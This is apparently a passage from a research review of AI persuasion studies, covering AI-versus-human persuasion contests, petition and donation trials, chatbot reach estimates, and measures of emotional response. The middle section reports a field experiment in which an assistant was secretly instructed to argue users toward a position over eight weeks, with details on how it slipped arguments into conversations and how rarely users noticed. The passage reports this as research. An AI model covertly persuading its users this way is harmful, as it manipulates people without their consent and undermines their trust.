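| Same, when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Change in accuracy compared with working alone, right answer | +12.2 pp | +7.8 pp |
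| Change in accuracy compared with working alone, wrong answer | −15.1 pp | −7.8 pp |

Because each question had a right answer, the experiment could show whether persuasion left people better or worse informed, which opinion ratings can't do. Claude was more persuasive than the humans when arguing for either right or wrong answers. Its lead was about three times as large for wrong answers, but that doesn't show it is especially good at deceiving people, because there was more room to mislead them than to help them. People working alone already got 70% of the questions right, so a persuader could gain at most 30 points by arguing for right answers and 70 by arguing for wrong ones. When the researchers dropped 12 questions that nearly everyone got right, Claude's lead for right answers fell from 3.5 points to 2.7, which could be chance. Its lead for wrong answers stayed close to 10.

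In a second study, DeepSeek v3 did better than humans only when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%). This evidence is weaker because the researchers compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first study instead of recruiting new ones.

Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, falling by about one point per question from about 13 points on the first to roughly 4 by the tenth, while the human persuaders held steady. Most of the fall came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After staying confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, quiz takers followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop among people who had resisted a human persuader in the same way. Liu and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, but it suggests that a single-conversation trial could overstate the advantage of a model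 that people talk to repeatedly.

The researchers attribute an estimated 1.4 points of Claude's 7.6-point lead to confident wording, such as its more frequent use of "absolutely" and "completely". Length may also have contributed. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14, even though the humans were being paid to win. The estimated contribution of length was 4.8 points, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so the data do not establish whether length had an effect.

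### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far of AI against human persuaders. It was posted in June 2026, and a November revision added a follow-up survey. Across four experiments, 6,923 listeners had 18,978 text conversations. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI model, and the control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The first three experiments used ten British policy issues and the same kind of 0 to 100 attitude rating as the 2025 experiments on model size and training, which Hackenburg also led.

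The researchers recruited several classes of human persuader:

- 132 laypeople, taken as they came from the recruitment website Prolific.
- 87 laypeople who had won through a four-round online persuasion tournament.
- 56 debaters who had competed at world championship level. Before the contest, each had about an hour and a half of practice conversations with real listeners.
- 19 canvassers from a British firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead.

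The experts competed for cash bonuses of up to £1,000, so lack of motivation is unlikely to explain their results. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, given the instruction about facts and evidence that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

The models were more persuasive than every class of human persuader. In the first two experiments, they moved listeners by an average of 13.9 points relative to the control group and led the debaters by 6.0 points. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved listeners by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the models did (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5). Slightly fewer listeners dropped out of the AI conversations in the first two experiments, which might have inflated the models' results. However, the models still led when the researchers corrected for dropout in the way least favourable to AI.

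These comparisons use averages, but the claim that AI beats the best people is about individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues report that no individual human persuader exceeded AI. They estimate that the true effects of persuaders within a class varied little, with an SD of about 0.7 points. If so, an outstanding debater might be a point or two above the rest, still well short of the models. But the debaters held only about 18 conversations each. With the spread of answers in the sample-size example above, a single debater's result would have a standard error of more than 3 points. Researchers could therefore use the trial to estimate how much debaters vary in general, but they would have had trouble identifying one exceptional persuader.

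Among listeners who began opposed to the position, 48% of those who talked with a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the type of human persuader. That is a large difference, but just over half of the opponents who talked with a model did not end up supporting the position, and these policy questions were much less personal than a religious conviction, so the result also does not support the idea that an AI can persuade anyone of anything.

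### Message length and speed

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters received a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. Afterwards they trailed the models by 4.1 points. Coaching may have narrowed the gap from 6.0 points, but the two figures come from different experiments, and the debaters who returned may have been more motivated than those who didn't.

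The same experiment included models that had to write and respond at roughly the debaters' pace. Imposing the delay was easy, but models told to write messages of a given length often missed it. The researchers therefore adjusted the requested length each day:

target = (51 − p × m) ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of conversations already collected, and m is the model's average message length so far. The researchers set the target length at 51 words to match the debaters' messages in the first experiment. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. Long and short messages would then roughly balance over the whole experiment.

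| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying (seconds) | Shortfall against unrestricted AI (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters (first experiment) | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

With these restrictions, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Over a typical six-turn conversation, an unrestricted model wrote about 1,760 words and a debater about 320. Because the restrictions changed both length and speed, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

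The researchers think the important difference was the number of fact-checkable claims. Restricted models made about 12 per conversation instead of 37, and listeners rated both the strength of their arguments and how much they taught nearly 12 points lower. Ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between humans and AI was indistinguishable from zero.

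This strengthens the case for information density, because the restriction was randomly assigned and the pattern also holds among the human persuaders. It does not prove the case, because the restricted models also had less room to explain each point, answer objections or repeat themselves, and a conversation with more claims usually has more of everything else. Confident wording does not seem to be the explanation here, since the models used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, unlike in the quiz.

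In the 2025 experiments, additional inaccurate claims had almost no association with persuasion, but this time accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with it. Both findings are correlational and they disagree, so neither should carry much weight alone. Listeners' impression that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that was false.

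The restricted condition shows that, message for message, the models were about as persuasive as coached debaters, and that they pulled ahead because the medium let them write five times as much with no delay. The rules widened that gap, since nobody could copy and paste and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster. In speech, a debater could deliver perhaps 150 words a minute instead of about 35, while a model would have to slow down for listeners to follow it.

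The AI's lead over human persuaders is still real. Nobody who uses a model to persuade by text has a reason to limit it to human speed, so the result without that limit is the relevant one for text chat. However, it can't be generalized to persuasion on a doorstep or in a television studio.

*This House Debates AI* (2026) reports a closer result from formal debates between a language model and human experts, with five raters judging each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters on average score. Raters put it ahead on clarity, confidence and formality, but level with the humans on convincingness, evidence and originality. An opponent in a debate can answer every claim, while an ordinary listener in a chat rarely knows enough to do that. The measured outcome also differs, because raters choose the better performance and may do so without changing their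 own minds much.

### Real money for charity

Listeners can change a rating without giving anything up, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave each listener a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what individual donations achieve. The researchers chose this strategy because earlier work had found that conversations full of general information were less effective at getting people to act.

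Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence relative to the control group (interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) is clearly above zero. The researchers' summary that AI was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been much smaller or nearly twice as large. More people gave something after talking with Claude, but most of the gain seems to have come from donors giving larger amounts.

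Linch objects that the experiment overstates its result, since donations of pennies may be a poor guide to real giving. The objection has force because AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36.50 of their own money, while these listeners were deciding what to do with a small windfall they had just received in a study. The canvassers were also typing, which is not how they usually work. Still, the experiment establishes that the models' advantage isn't confined to opinion scales, which was worth checking because effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always go together.

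The study shows less about why people gave more. Listeners rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms the researchers asked about, including several its instruction did not emphasise. But the researchers note that people who feel convinced may rate everything about their partner more highly.

### Text, strangers and volunteers

All of these conversations were written exchanges between strangers. People often hear political arguments from friends or health advice from their own doctor, and a model that beats a stranger in a debate may not beat someone the listener already trusts. Salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also do better than the human persuaders in the trial.

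In response to concerns about the limits of text, the researchers cite other experiments that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages, and none from adding attentive listening to video conversations. Those findings make it less likely that warmth and presence would be enough for human persuaders to match AI. They don't address the typing problem, which speech would remove.

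The listeners were volunteers who earned about £12 an hour, and many returned for several sessions. The models' lead held in people's first session and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, so it doesn't depend on experienced participants or on one kind of person. But everyone had agreed to take part, so the subgroup checks can't show how people who would never begin a 14-minute political chat would respond.

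### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the listeners again, and 2,782 from the first three experiments rated the same issues, typically ten months after their conversation. In this group, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. The models' lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

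Listeners in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. By then, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the listeners gave.

Hackenburg and colleagues use the follow-up to answer the worry about demand effects, arguing that careless answers or a wish to please can't easily explain a change that lasts for months. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 may have faded because people forgot the arguments or because some of the original change was politeness, and a later survey can't show which. Demand effects are a smaller threat to the comparison between AI and humans, because both groups of listeners had just heard an argument for one side and the researchers had told neither group whether it came from a machine.

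The researchers also considered whether long, rapid messages persuade people by leaving them little chance to think of objections. Psychologists have found that opinions formed with less thought tend to fade sooner, so if this explanation were right, the models' effect should have faded faster than the humans'. Instead, the models kept 14% of their effect and the human persuaders kept 5%. But the human figure is very imprecise and could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter, so there is no good evidence that the models' effect lasts proportionally longer.

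Little of the effect remained after ten months, so any lasting influence depends largely on whether further conversations would renew it, which the researchers leave open. The quiz suggests that they could weaken it instead, because participants followed Claude less after seeing it argue confidently for a wrong answer.

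## From survey answers to ordinary life

A message changes the world only if it reaches someone who accepts it and then acts differently. Survey trials guarantee that the message reaches people, because researchers pay every participant to have the conversation. Most trials don't measure whether participants then act differently.

A chatbot's persuasive effect shrinks at each step between a conversation and a vote. Suppose one persuades 10 in every 100 people who discuss a ballot measure with it. If 2% of eligible voters have that discussion, it persuades 2 in every 1,000, and if half of those people vote, it gains one vote per 1,000 eligible voters. Doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or the number of people who talk to it would gain a second vote.

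### The price of a listener

The political scientist John Zaller called the first two steps receiving and accepting a message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) used his distinction to estimate the cost of winning votes with a chatbot. Three members of the team later produced the ranking of seven models. The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published the framework in 2026.

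The researchers first measured acceptance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to one group that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, while another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Relative to people who saw an unrelated video, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. In a second experiment, on three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

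To estimate the cost of the first step, the researchers ran advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, first offering no payment and then offering $1. Without payment, each conversation cost $3.68, including the cost of running the model. The cost of a vote is the cost of one contact divided by its lasting effect, which the researchers assumed was 5 percentage points, so a vote cost 3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74.

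| How the message reaches people | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, recruitment through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues reduced the video's survey effect but not the chatbot's. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would survive outside a survey, and used the lowest answer, 1%. With the median answer, 14%, the video's lasting effect would be 0.7 points and a vote would cost about $7. They acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people who arrived through Meta engaged less than survey participants did. But newer chatbots have been more persuasive than a video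 advocate on the same tuition question, so the estimate of how well chatbots persuade people who use them is probably out of date.

The figures on scale depend less on these assumptions. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 typed at least two messages to the chatbot. If half of all American adults saw it and responded at the same rate, a campaign would have about 1.1 million such conversations and gain about 57,000 votes. These totals may be too high, because people tend to respond more to a university than to other sponsors. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes.

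Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, concludes that it is easier for AI to be persuasive than to get someone's attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites the Meta and Prolific estimates among his evidence. Those estimates support his conclusion when a campaign has to recruit each listener. But a company that runs a popular chatbot already has listeners, and its influence is limited by how often they raise a subject on which the chatbot could persuade them.

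### How often politics comes up

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from 250,000 conversations that Americans had with Claude in one week of September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a broad category that includes dealing with government services. About 0.51% were about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations.

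These shares rose steeply as the vote approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, around ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also reports that people preferred information to recommendations.

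Some people do ask AI how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor and was torn between two other candidates. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Anthropic found that such requests were much more common in low-profile contests, including judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests and hear few competing arguments, so a biased answer might have more influence there than in a race for governor.

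### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot to find out what one could achieve in everyday use. In the summer of 2026 they e-mailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant and were paid for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Those who already used another AI model could transfer their preferences to the new assistant.

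The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (UBI) for the next eight weeks. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but at the end they had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI, like those in survey trials.

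The hidden instruction allowed the assistant to bring up UBI only when a conversation already touched on a related subject, such as jobs, taxes or poverty, and at most once per conversation. The assistant was to add one or two sentences as "a natural continuation, not a lecture".

Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (UBI) partly because there are many chances to bring it up. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter an argument about UBI, but after five weeks only a third had seen it mentioned. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. Without these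 additions, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks.

The assistant raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, but this reached most people because they averaged about 65 conversations each. A payment of $4 for every week with at least ten conversations encouraged this use. At the same rate of use, the 0.51% of Claude conversations that are about elections would mean one such conversation for every three people over eight weeks, though the people who discuss elections with a chatbot probably do so repeatedly. A topic's share of conversations can therefore make it look rarer than it is in people's lives.

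The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95% interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069, and the effect counts as statistically significant because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which checks only for movement towards the side the assistant argued. Measured as a yes-or-no vote, the effect was 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The open conversation's effects were 0.36 SD and 21 percentage points. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was building up.

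The models themselves could persuade people. In a separate survey trial with 1,000 people, one conversation about UBI moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the assistant's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, its other model. Persuasion was also possible when the instruction to persuade was hidden. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a randomly chosen half, a hidden instruction told the assistant to argue that social media benefits mental health. Compared with an instruction to give a balanced account, this moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and fell to 0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero, by the end of September.

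### What users noticed

People in the covert group were somewhat more likely than those with the ordinary assistant to say that their assistant was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it (both by 0.11 SD). The differences are about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and each is only just statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. The researchers added these questions late in the experiment and treat the results as exploratory.

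The covert group trusted the assistant as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages. This is weak evidence that a company could covertly persuade people without losing users or their trust, because the researchers were paying participants to keep using the assistant. Users of a commercial chatbot can leave without giving up a payment.

Open persuasion was far more noticeable than covert persuasion. People's ratings of how much the assistant was trying to persuade them were 1.55 SD higher after the open conversation than after a chat about autumn. Velez and colleagues also took 437 opening messages from covert conversations and generated the replies the assistant would have written under the open instruction. A model trained to predict which replies users prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher than the open ones. So a company whose assistant argued harder would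 probably annoy more people, but we can't tell from the experiment how many would stop using it.

### Dividing by exposure

The figure of 0.034 SD is an average over everyone assigned to the covert assistant, including people who never encountered its arguments. Researchers can estimate the effect on those who did, but not by simply comparing them with everyone else, because people who often discuss money with a chatbot may differ from other users in their views on UBI.

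The calculation relies on random assignment instead. Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to the covert assistant raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% above because it leaves out conversations that mentioned UBI without arguing the assigned side. If assignment had no effect on anyone else, then

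effect of assignment = 0.51 × effect on people it exposed + 0.49 × 0

0.034 = 0.51 × effect on people it exposed

The effect on people it exposed is therefore 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD, a calculation known as a Wald ratio. Using unrounded figures, the researchers get 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136.

The ratio needs two assumptions beyond random assignment. The first, the exclusion restriction, is that assignment changed attitudes only through the conversations counted as exposure. If hedged mentions of UBI also changed attitudes, the ratio will include their effect and be too high. The second, monotonicity, is that nobody would have encountered the argument with the ordinary assistant but not with the covert one. This is fairly safe here, because fewer than 1% of people with the ordinary assistant encountered such an argument.

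The result partly explains why the open conversation was about ten times as effective. Correcting for people who were never exposed doubles the covert effect, from 0.034 to 0.068 SD, but the open conversation's effect is still about five times as large. The rarity of persuasive conversations therefore explains only the smaller part of the difference.

One likely reason is that the covert arguments were brief. The sentences naming UBI totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Another likely reason is that the effect of the covert arguments faded, since they could have come weeks before the final questions, while the open conversation came immediately before them. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of exposure was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure but still well below 0.36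 SD. This comparison is only suggestive, because people's own behaviour determined whether they were in this group.

More exposure did not seem to strengthen the covert assistant's effect. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, yet the assistant moved both groups about equally. But the groups differed by only about one brief mention, so the effect of dozens is still unknown.

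### Overstated risk or too gentle a test

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey trials probably overstate the risk that chatbots pose to democracy. They found an effect near zero even though they had chosen an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, paid people to keep talking and added features to create openings for persuasion. They expect a smaller effect on abortion or in a presidential election, where opinions are firmer.

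Alternatively, the test may have been too gentle to show what a determined company could do. The assistant had one hidden instruction, on one issue, and no special training in persuasion. A company could train the model to persuade, choose slanted sources for its web searches, or have it argue for years on many issues. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the covert persuasion began, and they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content, which could have put them on guard. Velez and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits but reply that a more forceful campaign would be easier to detect. Independent auditors could send a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers had become more political.

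The experiment gives good reason not to multiply a survey effect of 21 points by the number of chatbot users, but it does not set an upper limit on covert influence. In the result about social media, a hidden instruction had about five times the effect of the UBI instruction when people were discussing the subject at length. A biased chatbot would have similar opportunities when users bring up an election themselves, which they do far more often in the days before they vote.

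Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to superhuman persuaders, the effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence that they are. This is evidence against very large effects but reveals little about small ones, because election results have no randomly assigned comparison group and a one-point shift couldn't be distinguished from the other causes of a close result.

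### From opinion to action

People who support a cause often do nothing for it, and a chatbot could get them to act without changing their opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. The article later appeared in *PNAS*.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. An AI model then tried to persuade some participants to sign, while a control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. Participants who then wanted to sign had to go to a separate web page, enter their name and e-mail address, agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition, and submit the form. The researchers counted only people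 who completed every step.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, the conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. Participants also gave the organisation 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4, and were 11.3 points more likely to keep it as the recipient of money they had raised instead of switching to another charity. They did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that earned money for the cause, but that result depended on a single petition. In the second experiment, in March 2026, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 points.

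These actions are real, as were the donations in the contest between Claude and professional canvassers, but they are easy. Signing took about a minute, and the request came right after a conversation that participants were paid to have. Someone who signs under these conditions may not attend a meeting or change their vote.

The experiments also tested whether the conversations that change opinions most also produce the most action. The first compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and the second compared eight persuasive strategies. Across these conditions, the effect on support for the petition was barely correlated with the effect on signing (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). With so few conditions, however, the 95% intervals run from roughly −0.5 to 0.6 and from −0.6 to 0.8, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderately strong link.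 The correlations also compare conditions, not individuals, so they don't mean that people who changed their minds failed to sign.

The results for information are stronger evidence that opinion and action respond to different things. In the first experiment, an instruction to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other persuasive instructions. But the two increased signing by similar amounts, 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the same instruction was among the best at changing opinions but produced the smallest increase in signing, 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones increased it by 20.6. A free choice among all the strategies produced the largest increase, 23.7 points.

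Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the pattern to a difference between persuading people and mobilising them. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who had. A developer that tested only whether a model changes opinions could therefore miss its ability to get existing supporters to act. The earlier work on facts is also limited as evidence about behaviour, because an instruction that makes a chatbot better at changing ratings may not make it better at changing what people do.

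*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) offers a parallel from outside politics, in household spending. The study surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some to talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally advised people to cut back. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their uncertainty and their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same. Researchers who measured only economic understanding would have concluded that the conversation had little effect.

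### What short-term measures leave out

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (July 2026), Wardle, Brown and Scales criticise equating persuasion with a change in attitude over one session. They argue that persuasion unfolds over time and can change what people do, where they look for information and which beliefs they still hold much later. They accept that randomised trials are good at establishing causes, but consider them insufficient on their own.

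Part of their criticism is about time and behaviour, and researchers have started to answer it. Several trials now follow people for months, and both the petition experiments and Google DeepMind's trials measure behaviour. But Velez and colleagues found such a small initial effect that they cancelled a planned follow-up, so nobody knows how long the effects of either the covert arguments or the open conversation lasted. They also did not measure whether a slanted assistant changed the news sources people used or the questions they later asked.

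The other part is how people understand the chatbot. One person may see it as a neutral expert and another as a mouthpiece for a company, so the same argument may affect them differently. Wardle and colleagues examined transcripts from a 2024 experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed it as naive, including one who told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

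Participants' beliefs about a chatbot matter when someone applies a trial's result elsewhere, though they don't bias the average effect within a randomised trial. An effect measured with an unfamiliar chatbot in a university study may not hold for a product whose users trust it with their medical questions, or for one whose owner they dislike. Trials can test this by randomly assigning what participants are told about the chatbot, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did.

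## What people feel when they read or hear AI output

Persuasion trials rarely record how people feel. Researchers who collect only ratings of agreement can't tell whether an AI model changed minds by making people angry or hopeful, or by calmly giving them facts.

### Expressed, recognised and felt emotion

The emotion a text expresses can differ from the emotion readers recognise in it and from the emotion they feel themselves. If a delivery company's chatbot writes, "We are heartbroken that your parcel is late," customers can recognise the grief it expresses, but most of them will feel irritated or amused. An automated hospital message that a biopsy found cancer may express no emotion and still terrify the person who opens it. A hurried reader may also miss the sarcasm in "Wonderful, another software update" and think the annoyed writer is pleased.

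The simplest way to measure expressed emotion is to count words. In *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025) reviewed 44 studies and report that AI-generated text contains fewer words tied to specific feelings, such as "hate" and "felt sick", and usually no rude or aggressive expressions. More than half of the studies used GPT-3.5, so newer models may write differently. Readers repeatedly judge AI-written replies to people in distress as more empathetic than human ones, although AI text would look rather unemotional on a word count. Word counts therefore seem a poor measure even of the emotion that readers recognise.

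### Asking people how they feel

The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) is a standard mood questionnaire that lists ten pleasant words, such as "enthusiastic", and ten unpleasant ones, such as "nervous". People rate from 1 to 5 how well each word describes them, and researchers add up the two lists separately because someone can be enthusiastic and nervous at once. Nearly all the pleasant words describe energetic states, so an AI reply that calms an anxious person may lower their negative total without raising their positive one.

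Other scales measure valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how intense or activated it is). In the Self-Assessment Manikin, people pick one cartoon figure from a row that runs from frowning to smiling and another from a row that runs from sleepy to agitated. This takes seconds and needs little language, but fear and anger get much the same score because both are unpleasant and intense. The two ratings are also related. Choi and Weber (2026) explain in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* that emotions plotted by valence and arousal tend to form a V, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant feelings are both more arousing than neutral ones.

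People usually answer these questions afterwards, when they may have forgotten a brief feeling or may report the one they think they should have had. Continuous ratings avoid the memory problem. For example, a listener moves a slider throughout a piece of music, so a moment of shock isn't lost in an overall average. But moving the slider distracts from the music, and the ratings lag behind the feeling by a second or more. A slider is also hard to use during a typed conversation, because the person's hands are busy.

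### Bodily signals

Bodily measures don't depend on what people are willing or able to report. Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so skin conductance rises with arousal. Heart rate often rises too, and pupils widen. None of these shows whether the feeling is pleasant, and a warm room can also raise skin conductance, talking can raise heart rate, and dim light or mental effort can widen pupils. In facial coding, trained people or software score movements such as a raised cheek or a lowered brow, which gives some information about whether the feeling is pleasant. However, people also smile to be polite and frown when they concentrate, and many read a moving text with a still face.

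Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025) combined several measures in *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*. They randomly assigned 88 people to watch 14 short video clips with one of three kinds of soundtrack: film music by human composers, music that the AI generator Stable Audio made from detailed descriptions of each clip, or music that it made only from numerical scores for the emotions each clip evoked.

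| Average for each group | Human composers | AI, detailed descriptions | AI, emotion scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt valence (1–9) | 5.44 | 5.39 | 5.48 |
| Felt arousal (1–9) | 4.93 | 5.40 | 5.56 |
| Pupil diameter (mm) | 4.20 | 4.37 | 4.31 |
| Skin resistance (thousand ohms; lower means more aroused) | 345 | 439 | 287 |
| How well the music fitted the clip (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.76 | 3.43 |
| How familiar the music seemed (1–5) | 3.31 | 3.13 | 3.00 |

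People found the AI soundtracks more arousing than the human-made music and their pupils were wider, while valence (how positive or negative they felt) hardly differed. But skin measurements showed the least arousal in the group that heard AI music made from detailed descriptions. Fišer and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar music takes more effort to process, which would widen the pupils without any stronger feeling. The AI generator also made new music for each clip, while the researchers chose the human music from a database of 110 existing excerpts, so the differences between groups could come from the music being custom-made as much as from AI.

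The differences are also less certain than the published tests imply. For felt arousal, the test statistic of 2.9 matches a calculation that treats one person's 14 answers as if they came from 14 different people, which gives a standard error of about 0.16 points. If each person gave the same answer all 14 times, the standard error would be 0.58 points, larger than the 0.46-point difference. The correct value is somewhere between the two. For pupil and skin measurements, the standard error is probably closer to the upper end of its range, because these measurements differ a lot between people even at rest.

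Listeners' beliefs about the composer may matter as much as the sound. *Exploring listeners' perceptions of AI-generated and human-composed music for functional emotional applications* (2025) reports an experiment with calm and upbeat tracks whose composer was labeled correctly, incorrectly or not at all. Regardless of the label, participants were more likely to rate the human music as effective at evoking the intended feeling. But their emotional responses did not differ significantly, and they tended to prefer the AI music. According to MIT Media Lab's *What listeners feel vs. what they say*, listeners were often more moved by a track when they believed a person had composed it. Asking only which track people preferred would have been a poor way to measure which one moved them.

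### Language models as raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use an emotion classifier, a program that labels text with emotions such as "joy" or "fear", or ask a language model for a rating. Choi and Weber asked two small open models to label comments from Reddit, an online forum, with one of 27 emotions or "neutral". Gemma-2-9B agreed with the human label about 19% of the time and Mistral-7B about 14%. Both did better than random guessing, which would agree just under 4% of the time, but labels that are wrong more than four times in five are too unreliable to use. Larger models probably do better. Even a perfect score would only show that a model can recognise emotion in text, because the human raters labelled the emotions they saw in other people's comments, not what they felt while reading them.

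Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, found much closer agreement on an easier task. They took published collections of words and photographs that large groups of people had already rated, and gave five models the same instructions. They ran each model 20 times to imitate 20 participants, then compared the average model rating of each item with the average human rating.

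GPT-4o's ratings of words correlated with human ratings at 0.89 to 0.93 for happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust, 0.90 for valence, and 0.79 for arousal. For one set of photographs, the correlations were 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal. Across all the models and collections, correlations for arousal ranged from 0.59 to 0.81. Two sets of ratings share about 81% of their variance at a correlation of 0.9, but only about 35% at 0.59.

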